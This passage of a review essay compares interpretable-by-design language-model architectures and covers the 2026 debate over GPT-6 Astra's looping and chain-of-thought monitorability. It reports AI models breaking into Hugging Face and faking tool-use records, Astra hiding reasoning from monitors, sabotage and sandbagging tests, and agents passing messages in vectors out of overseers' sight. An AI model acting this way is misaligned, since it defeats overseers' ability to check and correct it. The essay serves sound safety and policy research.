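Eᵢⱼ(x) = Vⱼ σ(Uᵢ x)

Uᵢ is an input half, Vⱼ is an output half and σ is a nonlinear function. Biases are omitted. Pairing every input half with every output half gives 512 × 512 = 262,144 experts, so the number of experts grows with the square of the number of stored halves.

The router scores an expert's input and output halves separately and multiplies the scores. Suppose it gives input halves 3 and 7 weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and output halves 5 and 9 weights of 0.5 each. Four experts run: (3, 5) and (3, 9) with weight 0.3 each, and (7, 5) and (7, 9) with weight 0.2 each. The router can't pick (3, 5) and (7, 9) without the other two, although Monet loosens this restriction by using several sets of scores at once.

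This design also loses the usual efficiency of a mixture of experts. With so many experts, it is impractical to send each token only to its chosen ones, so Monet computes every expert half for every token and then multiplies most of the results by zero.

Monet scores slightly lower than dense models of similar size. Park and colleagues trained Monet and LLaMA-style dense models on 100 billion tokens each. Across eight benchmarks, the better version of Monet, with 4.1 billion parameters, averaged 51.1%, while a dense model with 3.8 billion averaged 52.0%. With five worked examples in the prompt, Monet averaged 55.0% and the dense model 56.7%.

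The evidence that single experts are interpretable consists mainly of selected examples. One expert, labelled "Chemical Compounds", responds to formulas such as SO₂ and CCl₄. But several of its strongest activations are on names such as "Formula F2", which suggests it may respond partly to how formulas are written.

Stronger evidence comes from removing knowledge. Park and colleagues switched off experts associated with a subject, a programming language or toxic text, and report that this didn't degrade the model's general performance. This suggests that groups of experts hold fairly separate knowledge. Individual experts may still have more than one meaning, since a group can be specific to biology even if each member handles a mixture of biological topics. Smaller edits are awkward because each input half is shared by 512 experts, so disabling one half changes all 512.

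In the chess comparison, both versions of Monet had lower coverage than the dense baseline. Yang and colleagues suspect that multiplying the scores of shared halves prevents experts from working independently. But their test scored single neurons, and the main claim about Monet concerns its experts. They were also proposing a rival design, so an independent comparison on ordinary text would be more convincing.

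### Experts with a single neuron

In *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026) shrink each expert to one neuron. They call these experts rank-1 because each reads the residual stream along one direction and writes along another. An analyst can use the logit lens to decode the direction an expert writes along. For example, one expert in the last layer promotes "before", "after", "prior" and "earlier".

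The router is also meant to be interpretable. It gives each expert a fixed point in a 64-dimensional space, places each token in the same space, and picks the experts whose points are closest in direction to the token's. An analyst can therefore compare experts by their positions without running any text through the model.

Ternovtsii and Bilak's own inspection doesn't support their description of these experts as "monosemantic by construction". They looked at the ten words that each of 8,192 experts promoted most. About 15% of experts had a single clear category, 8% read one concept and wrote another (such as a verb stem and its endings), and 12% handled very frequent words and stray symbols. The remaining 65% were moderately polysemantic. An expert that reads one direction is simple to describe mathematically, but that direction can still mix concepts.

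Steering worked well for some categories. Shifting tokens' positions towards an expert for time words raised the probability of time words by a median of 321% across 44 prompts. The median rise for geographic words was 56%. The shift changes the scores of every expert in the layer, though, so the effect can't be attributed to one expert alone.

Blocking a single expert is a more specific test. This lowered the probability of time words by 34% and of geographic words by 23%, but blocking the experts chosen for numbers and for linking words such as "moreover" had almost no effect. Blocking random experts had no effect, but this is a weak control because a random expert among 1,024 would seldom have run on those prompts anyway. Rewriting the geographic expert's output was more informative, as it cut the probability of geographic words by 46% and changed nothing on control prompts.

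Models with an ordinary linear router could be steered about as strongly as those with a cosine router. The ordinary router also gave a lower perplexity, 32.76 compared with 33.93 and 34.62 for two versions of the cosine router. Cosine routing therefore mainly makes experts easier to find. All of these models have fewer than 85 million parameters, and the comparison doesn't show how much shrinking the experts to one neuron hurt performance.

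### The training recipe mattered more than the router

Cosine routing might still make experts more specialised. Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026) tested this in *Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*. They trained models that differed only in the router, with 256 larger experts in each of four layers and three random starts. Perplexity was 12.57 with cosine routing and 12.45 with linear routing. Under a second training schedule, the order reversed, with 12.52 for cosine and 12.57 for linear.

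Three language models then rated how coherent each expert's typical tokens were, without being told which router had produced them. The ratings covered 2,041 experts from one random start.

| Judge | Cosine router | Linear router |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.32 | 7.20 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 6.86 | 6.72 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.95 | 5.76 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. The training schedule had a larger effect on an automatic measure of how similar in meaning an expert's tokens are. Models that began with one expert per token and later used four scored about 0.36 with either router, while models that began with two scored about 0.33.

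Ternovtsii and Bilak conclude that the training recipe drives specialisation. Besides the schedule, the recipe penalises experts that receive too few or too many tokens and ignores the blank tokens that pad short texts. The evidence that the router matters little is stronger than the evidence for any one part of the recipe, because a closely related automatic measure barely tracked the judges' ratings. The judges also classed about half of the experts as specialising in syntax, such as punctuation and word endings, so a high coherence score often reflects grammar more than meaning.

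*Interpretable by Construction*, a LessWrong status report on a tiny-expert project that builds on Monet, is more cautious, calling its title "the guiding vision, not a property I've demonstrated". The project's models group rank-1 experts into pools, and some pools specialise in code, biomedical text or academic citations without being assigned those subjects. According to the report, the project hasn't yet shown that single experts represent single features, that the experts' functions explain the model's behaviour, or that the design can compete at scale. The test models have fewer than a billion parameters and trained for less than a day on one or two GPUs.

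### Deciding in advance where knowledge goes

All the designs above leave what each expert learns to training, but developers can choose it themselves. DEMix, an earlier design that Ternovtsii and Bilak mention, routes text by domain, so legal and medical text can go to different experts. In gradient routing, training examples on a chosen subject update only a reserved set of parameters. If virology papers update only module B, for instance, deleting B should remove much of what the model learned from them.

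This approach depends on labels, so virology in an unlabelled news article may still train the rest of the model. Some virology also overlaps with biology that the developer wants to keep. The developer knows what module B is for and can predict roughly what deleting it will do, but the computation inside B can be as hard to interpret as that of any dense model.

### HiPPO Zoo: a recurrent state with a stated meaning

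Goffinet, Hanks and Carlson (2026), in *HiPPO Zoo*, return to HiPPO, an older approach in which mathematics, not training, fixes the meaning of each coordinate of the recurrent state. A HiPPO state describes the recent past of a signal f as a sum of standard curves:

f(t − τ) ≈ s₀P₀(τ) + s₁P₁(τ) + s₂P₂(τ) + …

Here τ is the distance into the past, the P's are polynomials chosen in advance, and the s's are the coordinates of the state.

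As a simplified example, let τ run from 0 (now) to 1 (the oldest point remembered), and use only the curves 1 and 1 − 2τ. The state (3, 2) then represents the past as 3 + 2(1 − 2τ). That gives 5 now, 3 halfway back and 1 at the oldest point, so the signal has been rising. The first coordinate is the signal's average level, the second is its trend, and further coordinates add finer detail.

The state follows a linear rule, with s for the whole state:

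ds/dt = A s + b f

The choice of curves determines A and b, so training doesn't alter them. This keeps the meaning fixed, but the model can't learn what to remember. Goffinet and colleagues add such abilities back in five variants, each with its own visible mechanism. Salience HiPPO, for example, multiplies the right side of the rule by a learned number g. If g is 3 for an important token and 0.1 for filler, ten filler tokens together take up a third as much of the memory as one important token. Plotting g shows directly which tokens get more of the memory.

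In tests on artificial tasks with models of about 25,000 parameters, Salience HiPPO copied the important tokens from a sequence with 100% accuracy, compared with 81% for S4D, an earlier state space model of similar size. A variant with an explicit memory for pairs scored 100% at recalling which tokens were paired, while the other models scored close to chance. But each variant did well only on the task that suited it. Salience HiPPO scored 27% on recall, and the pair-memory variant scored 66% on copying.

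Real text was much harder. Mamba had a perplexity of 5.54 when predicting Wikipedia text one character at a time, compared with 6.80 for basic HiPPO, 7.52 for Salience HiPPO and 20.41 for the pair-memory variant. Goffinet and colleagues recommend modern state space models when performance matters most and HiPPO when the memory has to be transparent.

The stated meaning is also limited, because in a language model the signal would usually be a learned activation, not a measurement such as temperature. An analyst could read from the state that channel 12 had been rising over the last hundred tokens, but would still need to find out what channel 12 represents.

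### Removing most of the weights

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) keep the transformer's layout mostly unchanged but force most of its weights to zero. After each training step, they keep only the largest weights in each matrix, and in the sparsest models about 1 weight in 1,000 remains. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few entries of the residual stream, which makes it difficult to spread a concept over many entries. An ordinary mixture-of-experts model is not sparse in this sense, because nearly all of its weights are nonzero even though it uses only some of them for each token.

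The researchers trained small models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple choices, such as whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could perform it with the rest of the model frozen at its average activation. At the same overall prediction loss, circuits in sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in dense models.

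The circuit for closing strings has only nine connections. One neuron in an early layer detects quotation marks, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where the model uses it to choose the matching closing mark.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets and averages that signal over all the text so far, so a long list should dilute the signal. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that the model would fail to close long nested lists correctly, and it did. Such lists also caused dense models of similar ability to fail. The correct prediction about new inputs is strong evidence that the researchers understood the mechanism.

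Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power, for both training and use, as dense models of similar ability. Part of the reason is that GPUs are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights break up the blocks. An H100 chip can do about 989 trillion operations per second in its block-multiplying units but only about 60 trillion outside them. Better software could narrow the gap, but Gao and colleagues argue that even specialised chips couldn't close it, because connecting scattered weights takes extra space on the chip.

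Within sparse models, removing more weights makes circuits smaller but predictions worse. Making the model larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improves both, but the researchers found it hard to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

The method could also be used to explain existing dense models, which would let developers keep their efficient models. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with linear maps called bridges that translate between their activations. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translated the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to output a single quotation mark. A second example, on line endings in code, worked less well, and the results are preliminary.

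### Comparing the costs

The table puts the prices side by side. For Monet and MoE-X, it uses the baselines closest in size.

| Design | Largest model tested on text or code | Main evidence of readability | Baseline | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoE-X | 555 million active parameters | Chess facts read from neurons, written descriptions | Switch model of the same size | Perplexity between 4% lower and 9% higher, depending on model size and dataset |
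| Monet | 4.1 billion parameters | Selected experts, removal of knowledge | Dense model with 3.8 billion parameters | 0.9 to 1.7 points of benchmark accuracy, and no saving in computation from running few experts |
| Cosine-routed rank-1 experts | 84 million parameters | Words that experts promote, steering | Similar model with a linear router | Perplexity 4% to 6% higher |
| HiPPO Zoo | Small character-level models | Meaning fixed by mathematics | Mamba | Perplexity 23% to 36% higher, or 268% for the pair-memory variant |
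| Weight-sparse transformers | Tens of millions of nonzero weights | Number of connections in a circuit | Dense model of similar ability | 100 to 1,000 times the computation |

Interpretability seems to require the least sacrifice when the design changes least. MoE-X is close to an ordinary mixture-of-experts model and sacrifices almost nothing compared with one, but much of its measured advantage over a dense model also appears in ordinary mixture-of-experts models. Weight-sparse transformers change the computation far more, require the greatest sacrifice and give the most detailed explanations.

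We can't tell from these figures which design gives the most interpretability for the performance it loses, because almost every group measured interpretability in its own way. An expert that promotes related words, a neuron that tracks a chess piece and a circuit with nine connections are different achievements. The chess test did compare several designs on one measure. Monet scored below the dense baseline, and MoE-X barely improved on the coverage of ordinary experts. The models are also small by current standards, so a difference of a few percent in perplexity between 84-million-parameter models is weak evidence of how much performance a model thousands of times larger would lose.

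### Do readable parts give a readable whole?

Parts of a model that look clear individually can have a different meaning in combination. A comment on *Interpretable by Construction* gives an example with two experts, where the first alone represents "dog", the second alone represents "cat", and both together represent "bird". Labelling each expert separately would miss "bird". Training rewards such combinations because they represent more concepts with the same number of active experts, which the project limits to 12 per layer for each token. Its author proposes to check whether pairs of experts that are often active together show patterns that their separate behaviour wouldn't predict.

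Ternovtsii and Bilak found that combined edits can also interfere. Steering towards time words alone raised their probability by 567%. The gain fell to 41% when they also steered towards geographic words in the same layer, but only to 513% when the second edit targeted number words in another layer. They attribute the interference to the way their edit shifts all the scores in a layer, so it may reflect the edit more than the experts.

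Most of these designs also make only one kind of layer more readable. MoE-X, Monet and the rank-1 models keep standard attention layers, whose heads can combine several functions, as in any transformer. A complete list of expert labels would therefore leave out how information moves between tokens.

Weight-sparse models come closest to a readable whole because the constraint covers every layer. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested how far this goes by trying to explain single weights across all kinds of text, not just in one task. They set a weight to zero, found the tokens where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a rule for when the weight matters. The rule's score is

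score = min(recovery, 1 − inverse)

Recovery is the share of the damage removed by restoring the weight only where the rule applies. Inverse is the share removed by restoring it only where the rule doesn't apply. Suppose deleting a weight raises the loss by 0.010. If restoring it where the rule applies reduces that increase to 0.002, recovery is 0.8. If restoring it everywhere else reduces the increase only to 0.009, inverse is 0.1. The score is the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse, so here it is min(0.8, 0.9) = 0.8, which passes the threshold of 0.75.

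On text that the language model hadn't seen, 15% of the nonzero weights reliably passed in one of Gao and colleagues' models and 9.6% in another sparse model. In a dense model with the same architecture as the second sparse model, 1.5% reliably passed, and in the dense Pythia-70m, 0.4% did. Sparsity helps, but most of the nonzero weights in the sparse models still have no reliable short description. Even a successful rule for when a weight matters doesn't explain what the weight computes.

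Circuits also grow quickly as tasks get harder. The main components of the string-closing circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, including the nine that the task uses. The corresponding components for the bracket task have about 1,500, and Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace that circuit without examples of the task. Each of the three circuits they explained by hand took a researcher about a day. They expect circuits for complex behaviour in more capable models to be extremely large, and accept that some behaviour may have no simple description. An analyst could then understand every neuron and still be unable to follow how thousands of them produce one answer.

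## Could interpretability decide which architecture is used?

Developers have mostly cited efficiency and accuracy as their reasons for adopting mixture-of-experts and hybrid models. NVIDIA explains its mix of Mamba and attention layers by memory use and exact recall, and the OLMoE team argued for experts because they made training faster. These reasons don't concern how easy the model is to interpret.

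Interpretability researchers have mostly studied architectures that others had already chosen. They worked out hidden attention for Mamba and dictionaries of writes for Gated DeltaNet after those layers existed. Models built to be interpretable, such as Monet and weight-sparse transformers, are still small research models. No major developer appears to have chosen a flagship model's architecture because it was easier to interpret.

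A developer could still reject a design because it is hard to read. People debated this possibility publicly in September 2026, over OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The debate was about monitorability, particularly whether the model would keep writing down its reasoning, and hardly touched on neurons, routers or recurrent states.

### The Astra episode

On 1 September, two days before Astra's release, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new technique had improved the model's performance but would make models like it reveal less of their thinking. According to Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, the outlet relied on one anonymous source, who identified the technique as recurrent depth, or looping. (Neuralese is the field's nickname for reasoning in vectors that people can't read.) Gizmodo noted that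 The Information's article described OpenAI's use of looping as limited. Efficiency was again the attraction, because looping can reduce the computing power that each prompt needs at a time when many businesses complain about the price of the best models, as Kahn (2026) explains in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*.

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, wrote that this "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". He had just led Redwood's investigation of a July incident in which OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. The investigators relied heavily on the models' chains of thought. The models had also faked records of their tool use, and Greenblatt argued that long hidden reasoning would have let them build a much more convincing false story. He guessed from the article that Astra's looping was limited,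 and his main fear was that OpenAI would extend it until the model reasoned almost entirely in vectors.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Others thought the alarm was overdone. The LessWrong post *Astra is hard to monitor*, which collects many of these reactions, quotes a researcher posting as xuan, who compared looping to stacking more layers. Xuan would have worried more about a model that ran the equivalent of 100 passes before each token. Raschka similarly argued that reusing layers doesn't by itself suppress written reasoning, and that a bigger ordinary model would also need to write less.

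About four hours after the story broke, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied on X. He said he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting", and that the depth of the computation in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4".

That number limits how much looping Astra can contain, but it doesn't show whether Astra contains any. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's architecture when it released the model in 2023, so outsiders can't convert the ratio into a number of layers. Suppose GPT-4 had 100 layers. A model that ran 40 layers once and another 40 four times would run 200 in sequence, exactly at the limit, and so would a model with 200 separate layers and no loop. The increase is also fairly ordinary. Redwood Research estimates that opaque serial depth grows by a factor of 1.22 a year, and at that rate it would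 have doubled in the three and a half years after GPT-4.

The reply reassured some critics. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, who had called the report very bad if true, called the clarification great news. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said he wasn't much worried by twice GPT-4's effective layers, but was worried about a slippery slope towards many loops. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, thanked Pachocki for keeping the depth low and warned that other companies might not.

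OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, released on 3 September, was substantially less monitorable than earlier models. Astra wrote shorter chains of thought, and more often wrote almost nothing. It was also much better at following instructions about its chain of thought, such as avoiding certain words while solving a problem. In chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, it followed them 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated that the length of mathematics task Astra could handle without written reasoning had grown roughly tenfold, but cautioned that Astra might have seen the test problems in training.

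By then reports, official statements and inferences had become hard to tell apart.

| Claim | Who made it | How well established |
|---|---|---|
| Astra loops some of its layers | An anonymous source, through The Information | Pachocki didn't deny it, and promised more detail about the architecture later |
| OpenAI limited the looping to keep reasoning legible | OpenAI researchers, as Kahn reports | Plausible, but it rests on their word |
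| Depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4 | Pachocki | An official statement that outsiders can't check |
| Astra is less monitorable than earlier models | OpenAI and the AI Security Institute | Well supported by tests |
| Looping caused the drop | Some critics | OpenAI disputes it |

Press reports disagree about the first row. Kahn states as fact that OpenAI used recurrent depth, while Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputes The Information's story. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI ‘Thinks.’* notes that Pachocki called the reporting confused but did not deny that OpenAI used the technique. When Hashim asked for more detail, OpenAI referred him to Pachocki's post.

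The last row matters most for architecture. In the system card, OpenAI says it is "quite confident" that architectural changes don't explain Astra's greater control over its chain of thought. Tomek Korbak, an OpenAI alignment researcher, attributed the wider drop in monitorability to a jump in intelligence. But the card also links the greater control to Astra's improved ability to work without written reasoning, which looping would increase more directly than any other ability. A later OpenAI study found that some architectural changes do improve that ability. *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that the drop is too far off the earlier trend for capability alone to explain, although it doesn't show that looping explains the rest. Training the same model with and without the loop, then comparing the two at equal overall ability, would help settle whether it does.

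OpenAI released the model anyway, because its alignment tests had gone well. In simulations of 54,218 internal coding tasks, Astra's behaviour triggered 34 serious flags, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company also promised not to let monitoring get worse past a certain limit, which it didn't define, unless it finds other ways to show that its models are aligned. About a day before OpenAI announced the rollout, according to The Stack, Pachocki had written that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

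### Arguments for making readability a criterion

Both sides of the Astra dispute had already agreed that developers should weigh how their development decisions affect monitorability. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommended this in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. Korbak was then at the UK's AI Security Institute, and his co-authors came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several safety organisations. They included Greenblatt and, as Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, Pachocki.

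The argument applies especially to architecture. A developer can adjust a monitor after release, but has to settle the main design before spending most of the training budget. Changing that design later may mean training another model. Alex Mallen made a related point during the Astra debate, writing that if groups of agents come to communicate in vectors because it is more efficient, companies would face a huge cost in switching back to natural language. Developers should therefore weigh readability early, while a design is still a small prototype.

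The paper's weakness is that it recommends that developers consider monitorability without specifying how much weight to give it. OpenAI could consider it, accept some looping and still follow the advice. Outsiders couldn't tell whether the company had struck a reasonable balance.

Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), published a week after Astra's release, tries to supply that information. It asks companies to report the opaque serial depth of all their near-frontier models, meaning any general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public model of six months earlier. Redwood includes prototypes that only the company's own staff use, partly because a prototype is easier to abandon than a finished model.

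The outside checkers wouldn't need to see the architecture. Redwood suggests they could interview employees and give them a way to report false claims. A company could then publish its model's depth as a multiple of some open-weight model's depth, calculated by the same method. This would fix the main problem with Pachocki's number, which was measured relative to a secret model.

Redwood also proposes a measure that doesn't depend on counting layers. A company would test how much a design change raises the model's combined benchmark score, then repeat the test without letting the model write down its reasoning. Suppose the two scores have usually risen together, point for point. If a looped prototype gains 3 points overall but 9 without written reasoning, the change has helped hidden reasoning more than its general benefit would explain. A test like this could separate the effect of Astra's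 intelligence from the effect of its architecture.

Some problems would not show up in depth figures. For example, agents could communicate in vectors by exchanging parts of their attention caches, without adding much depth. Redwood therefore also asks for stress tests, in which researchers prompt or train a model to carry out a harmful side task without revealing the task in its chain of thought. It wants outside experts to see the unredacted results about every six months.

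The last part of the proposal comes closest to basing the choice of architecture on readability. Each company would publish a policy stating which architectures it considers risky, what evidence would change that judgment, and how it plans to trade performance against monitorability. Redwood leaves the policy's content to the company, so a company could comply fully and still choose the less readable design, though it would have to do so publicly.

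In *Suspicious Minds*, Cullen O'Keefe and Christoph Winter (2026) make the legal argument that unmonitorable AI undermines accountability, and that more capable AI must not come at the expense of scrutability. They open with the Hugging Face attack and other incidents in which AI agents got into outside systems. These cases show why the reasoning behind an action can matter as much as the action. If an agent deletes a company's backups, investigators can see the deletion in the log, but they will also want to know whether the agent mistook the backups for temporary files or was covering its tracks, because each calls for a different remedy.

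The best reply to the legal argument is that a court or regulator can demand evidence without demanding a particular architecture. Detailed logs, strict liability for the company or independent checks on the output might be enough in many cases. A readable model could also be unsafe for a given job, and readability wouldn't show that anyone had authorised the model to do that job. The legal argument is strongest for agents that act with little supervision, where nobody can check the output before it does damage.

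### Arguments against, and the replies

Competition is the most obvious obstacle to choosing an architecture for its interpretability. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs*, a post written at the research group Aether, doubts that companies would stick with readable reasoning for long if models that reason in vectors became much more capable. *Astra is hard to monitor* describes monitorability as both a private and a public good. A company benefits from being able to read its own model, but much of the benefit goes to everyone else, so each company will tend to give up too much monitorability. Companies are therefore unlikely to keep using low-depth architectures if high-depth ones work better.

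Companies still benefit considerably from chains of thought, which they use to debug models and detect misuse. OpenAI monitors all tool use by Astra, for outside customers as well as its own staff, and its *Safety overview* (2026) says this takes significant computing power. Micah Carroll, who works on safety at OpenAI, expects monitorability to become a bottleneck for responsible developers, because the same small amount of misalignment does more damage in a more capable model. If he is right, a developer that gives up monitoring may end up with a model it doesn't dare use. But this mainly restrains companies that notice the danger in time, and one that doesn't could still push the others to follow.

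A second objection is that readable designs give up too much capability. The interpretable designs described earlier require anywhere from almost no extra computation to hundreds of times as much. Written reasoning also loses information each time the model picks a token. With a vocabulary of 100,000, a token carries at most about 17 bits, while a residual stream vector with 4,000 entries of 16 bits each can hold 64,000 bits. Most of those bits may not be worth passing on, but it would be surprising if words were the best possible format for a machine's intermediate results.

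So far, though, reasoning in vectors has made models harder to train. When a transformer trains on a text, it can process every token at once, because it already has them all. But each vector in a chain of reasoning depends on the one before, so the model has to compute them in order. *13 Arguments* describes this as one of the main reasons nobody had made such models work at scale. It also notes that models learn from enormous amounts of text in which people spell out their reasoning, and that no such collection exists for reasoning in vectors.

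This defence is much weaker against looping, because a looped model repeats its layers but can still process all the tokens in a training text together on each pass. Modest looping also wouldn't count as neuralese by the post's definition, which requires more than 10,000 serial operations between readable steps. By the post's rough count, the 94 layers of Qwen3-235B perform 470 serial operations, so running them all four times would bring the total to 1,880. A company could therefore take several small steps away from readable reasoning before reaching the training inefficiency that makes the large step unattractive. According to the post, companies are also spending a growing share of their computing power on training after pretraining, where the disadvantage of latent reasoning is smaller.

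Others hold that developers can adopt a design first and learn to interpret it later. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon predicted that within a year, monitors based on a model's internals would be at least as good as chain-of-thought monitors in every respect. Work on Mamba gives this view some support. Researchers adapted steering, lenses, probes and patching to it fairly quickly, and also found ways to read its state. They also decoded the vectors of small latent reasoning models more successfully than many people would have expected.

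But those successes came mostly on small models, and at least one of the methods, Young's dictionaries, failed on a larger one. Greenblatt replied to roon that he didn't expect strong, working tools within a year. He added that internal monitors could also come to outperform chain-of-thought monitors simply because written reasoning had become worthless. Charles Foster answered that anyone who wants to rely on such tools has to develop and prove them first. In the meantime, developers would be running a capable model that they couldn't read. Another advantage of a chain of thought is that a judge or a journalist can follow it, whereas a list of active features means little to most people.

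The last objection is that written reasoning may not be worth protecting because it doesn't reliably show why a model acted. In one test of Astra, the prompt included a patient's opinion about a health question. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the chain of thought gave a seemingly independent reason. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI called chain-of-thought monitoring "a fundamentally unsound basis for safety" and argued against making legible reasoning a principle.

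OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that monitoring the chain of thought can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. The advantage depends on the type of misbehaviour. When OpenAI instructed Astra to secretly sabotage its systems, monitors that saw the actions did much better than monitors that saw only the reasoning. Actions are less informative when a model deliberately does badly on a test, because the result looks the same as a lack of ability.

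A reasoning trace is most trustworthy when the model can't do the task without it. OpenAI gave Astra a hidden mathematics problem to solve alongside its main task, and a monitor looking for irrelevant mathematics caught it every time. OpenAI concludes that evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need no written reasoning. *Astra is hard to monitor* objects that a model can write down the calculations it needs while leaving out its intentions. Evasion is therefore probably possible on more tasks than OpenAI suggests.

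These doubts are a reason for developers to sacrifice less for readable reasoning, but they don't justify giving it up for a small gain in efficiency. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation argued to Achiam that a useful tool shouldn't be broken early, without a replacement, just because it will break eventually.

### Four conditions

Interpretability could most easily decide between two designs of nearly equal quality, because developers would give up almost nothing by choosing the more interpretable one. The closest examples in the research literature are the comparisons of MoE-X with an ordinary mixture-of-experts model and of cosine routers with linear ones, though the two kinds of router didn't clearly differ in interpretability either. No major developer is known to have used interpretability to choose between similarly good designs.

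Such ties may be rare in practice. A 1% performance gap can look trivial to a researcher but be worth a great deal of money to a company that serves millions of users. A developer would also have to train both designs at a realistic size and compare them on a common measure of readability, and most groups have used their own.

A rule could determine which architecture is used even when the designs aren't equal. So could a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, if the argument depended on readable reasoning. The nearest thing to such a rule is the EU's code of practice. According to Constantin, it requires companies to report on monitorability to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees general-purpose models. This obliges a company to describe a decline in monitorability but doesn't forbid one.

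OpenAI's undefined limit on further decline in monitorability could become a constraint on architecture, since it would apply to a model whatever the cause of its opacity. For now, the company is free to decide where the limit lies and whether a model has reached it. A developer can also make a safety case that doesn't rest mainly on monitoring. For Astra, OpenAI argued that the model was better aligned than its predecessor and treated monitoring as an additional layer of protection. *Astra is hard to monitor* argues in reply that some of the evidence for better alignment came from reading Astra's chain of thought, so the drop in monitorability weakens that evidence. No regulator or safety case is known to have stopped a developer from using an architecture because people couldn't read it.

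Pachocki has called for widely mandated safety bars, enforced by auditors, governments or international bodies. According to Axios, he also told reporters that OpenAI had been talking to outside organisations about concrete standards. Dean Ball, who supported OpenAI's denial that Astra uses neuralese, wants independent experts to scrutinise architectural decisions and report to the government and the public. Support for some kind of outside check is therefore broader than the dispute suggested.

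Rejecting or limiting one feature, such as passing vectors from the last layer back to the first, is much less demanding than choosing between whole architectures, because nobody has to show that a transformer is easier to interpret than a hybrid.

Astra may be an example of this. If the accounts that Kahn reports are accurate, OpenAI had a technique that improved its model but used less of it than it could have, to keep the reasoning legible. Korbak went further and said he hoped the leading labs would commit never to train a frontier-scale recurrent model. He evidently meant a model that reasons at length in vectors, since he said that no recurrent model of that scale existed yet. The reports about Astra are the best evidence that readability has influenced the architecture of a leading model, but they are second-hand. Nobody outside OpenAI can say how much performance the company gave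 up, or whether unstable training would have limited the looping anyway.

A voluntary cap is also easy to raise. Each increase, such as from two passes to three, is small, and the developer can point to the previous one as proof that nothing went wrong. That is why several of Astra's critics worried more about the precedent than about the model, and why Jasmine Wang and Adler called for a standard that binds several labs at once.

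Buyers could push developers towards more interpretable architectures by refusing models they can't monitor. *13 Arguments* says that customers value readable reasoning because it helps them improve prompts and work out why a model ignored an instruction. But no large customer is known to have made readability a condition of purchase, and Astra's system card didn't stop OpenAI from selling the model. Many customers would also struggle to check what they were buying. Apollo Research, which OpenAI invited to test Astra, had to compare it with GPT-5.5 because Apollo had no access to the chain of thought of the more recent GPT-5.6 Sol. Businesses are more vocal about wanting cheaper models, which favours looping.
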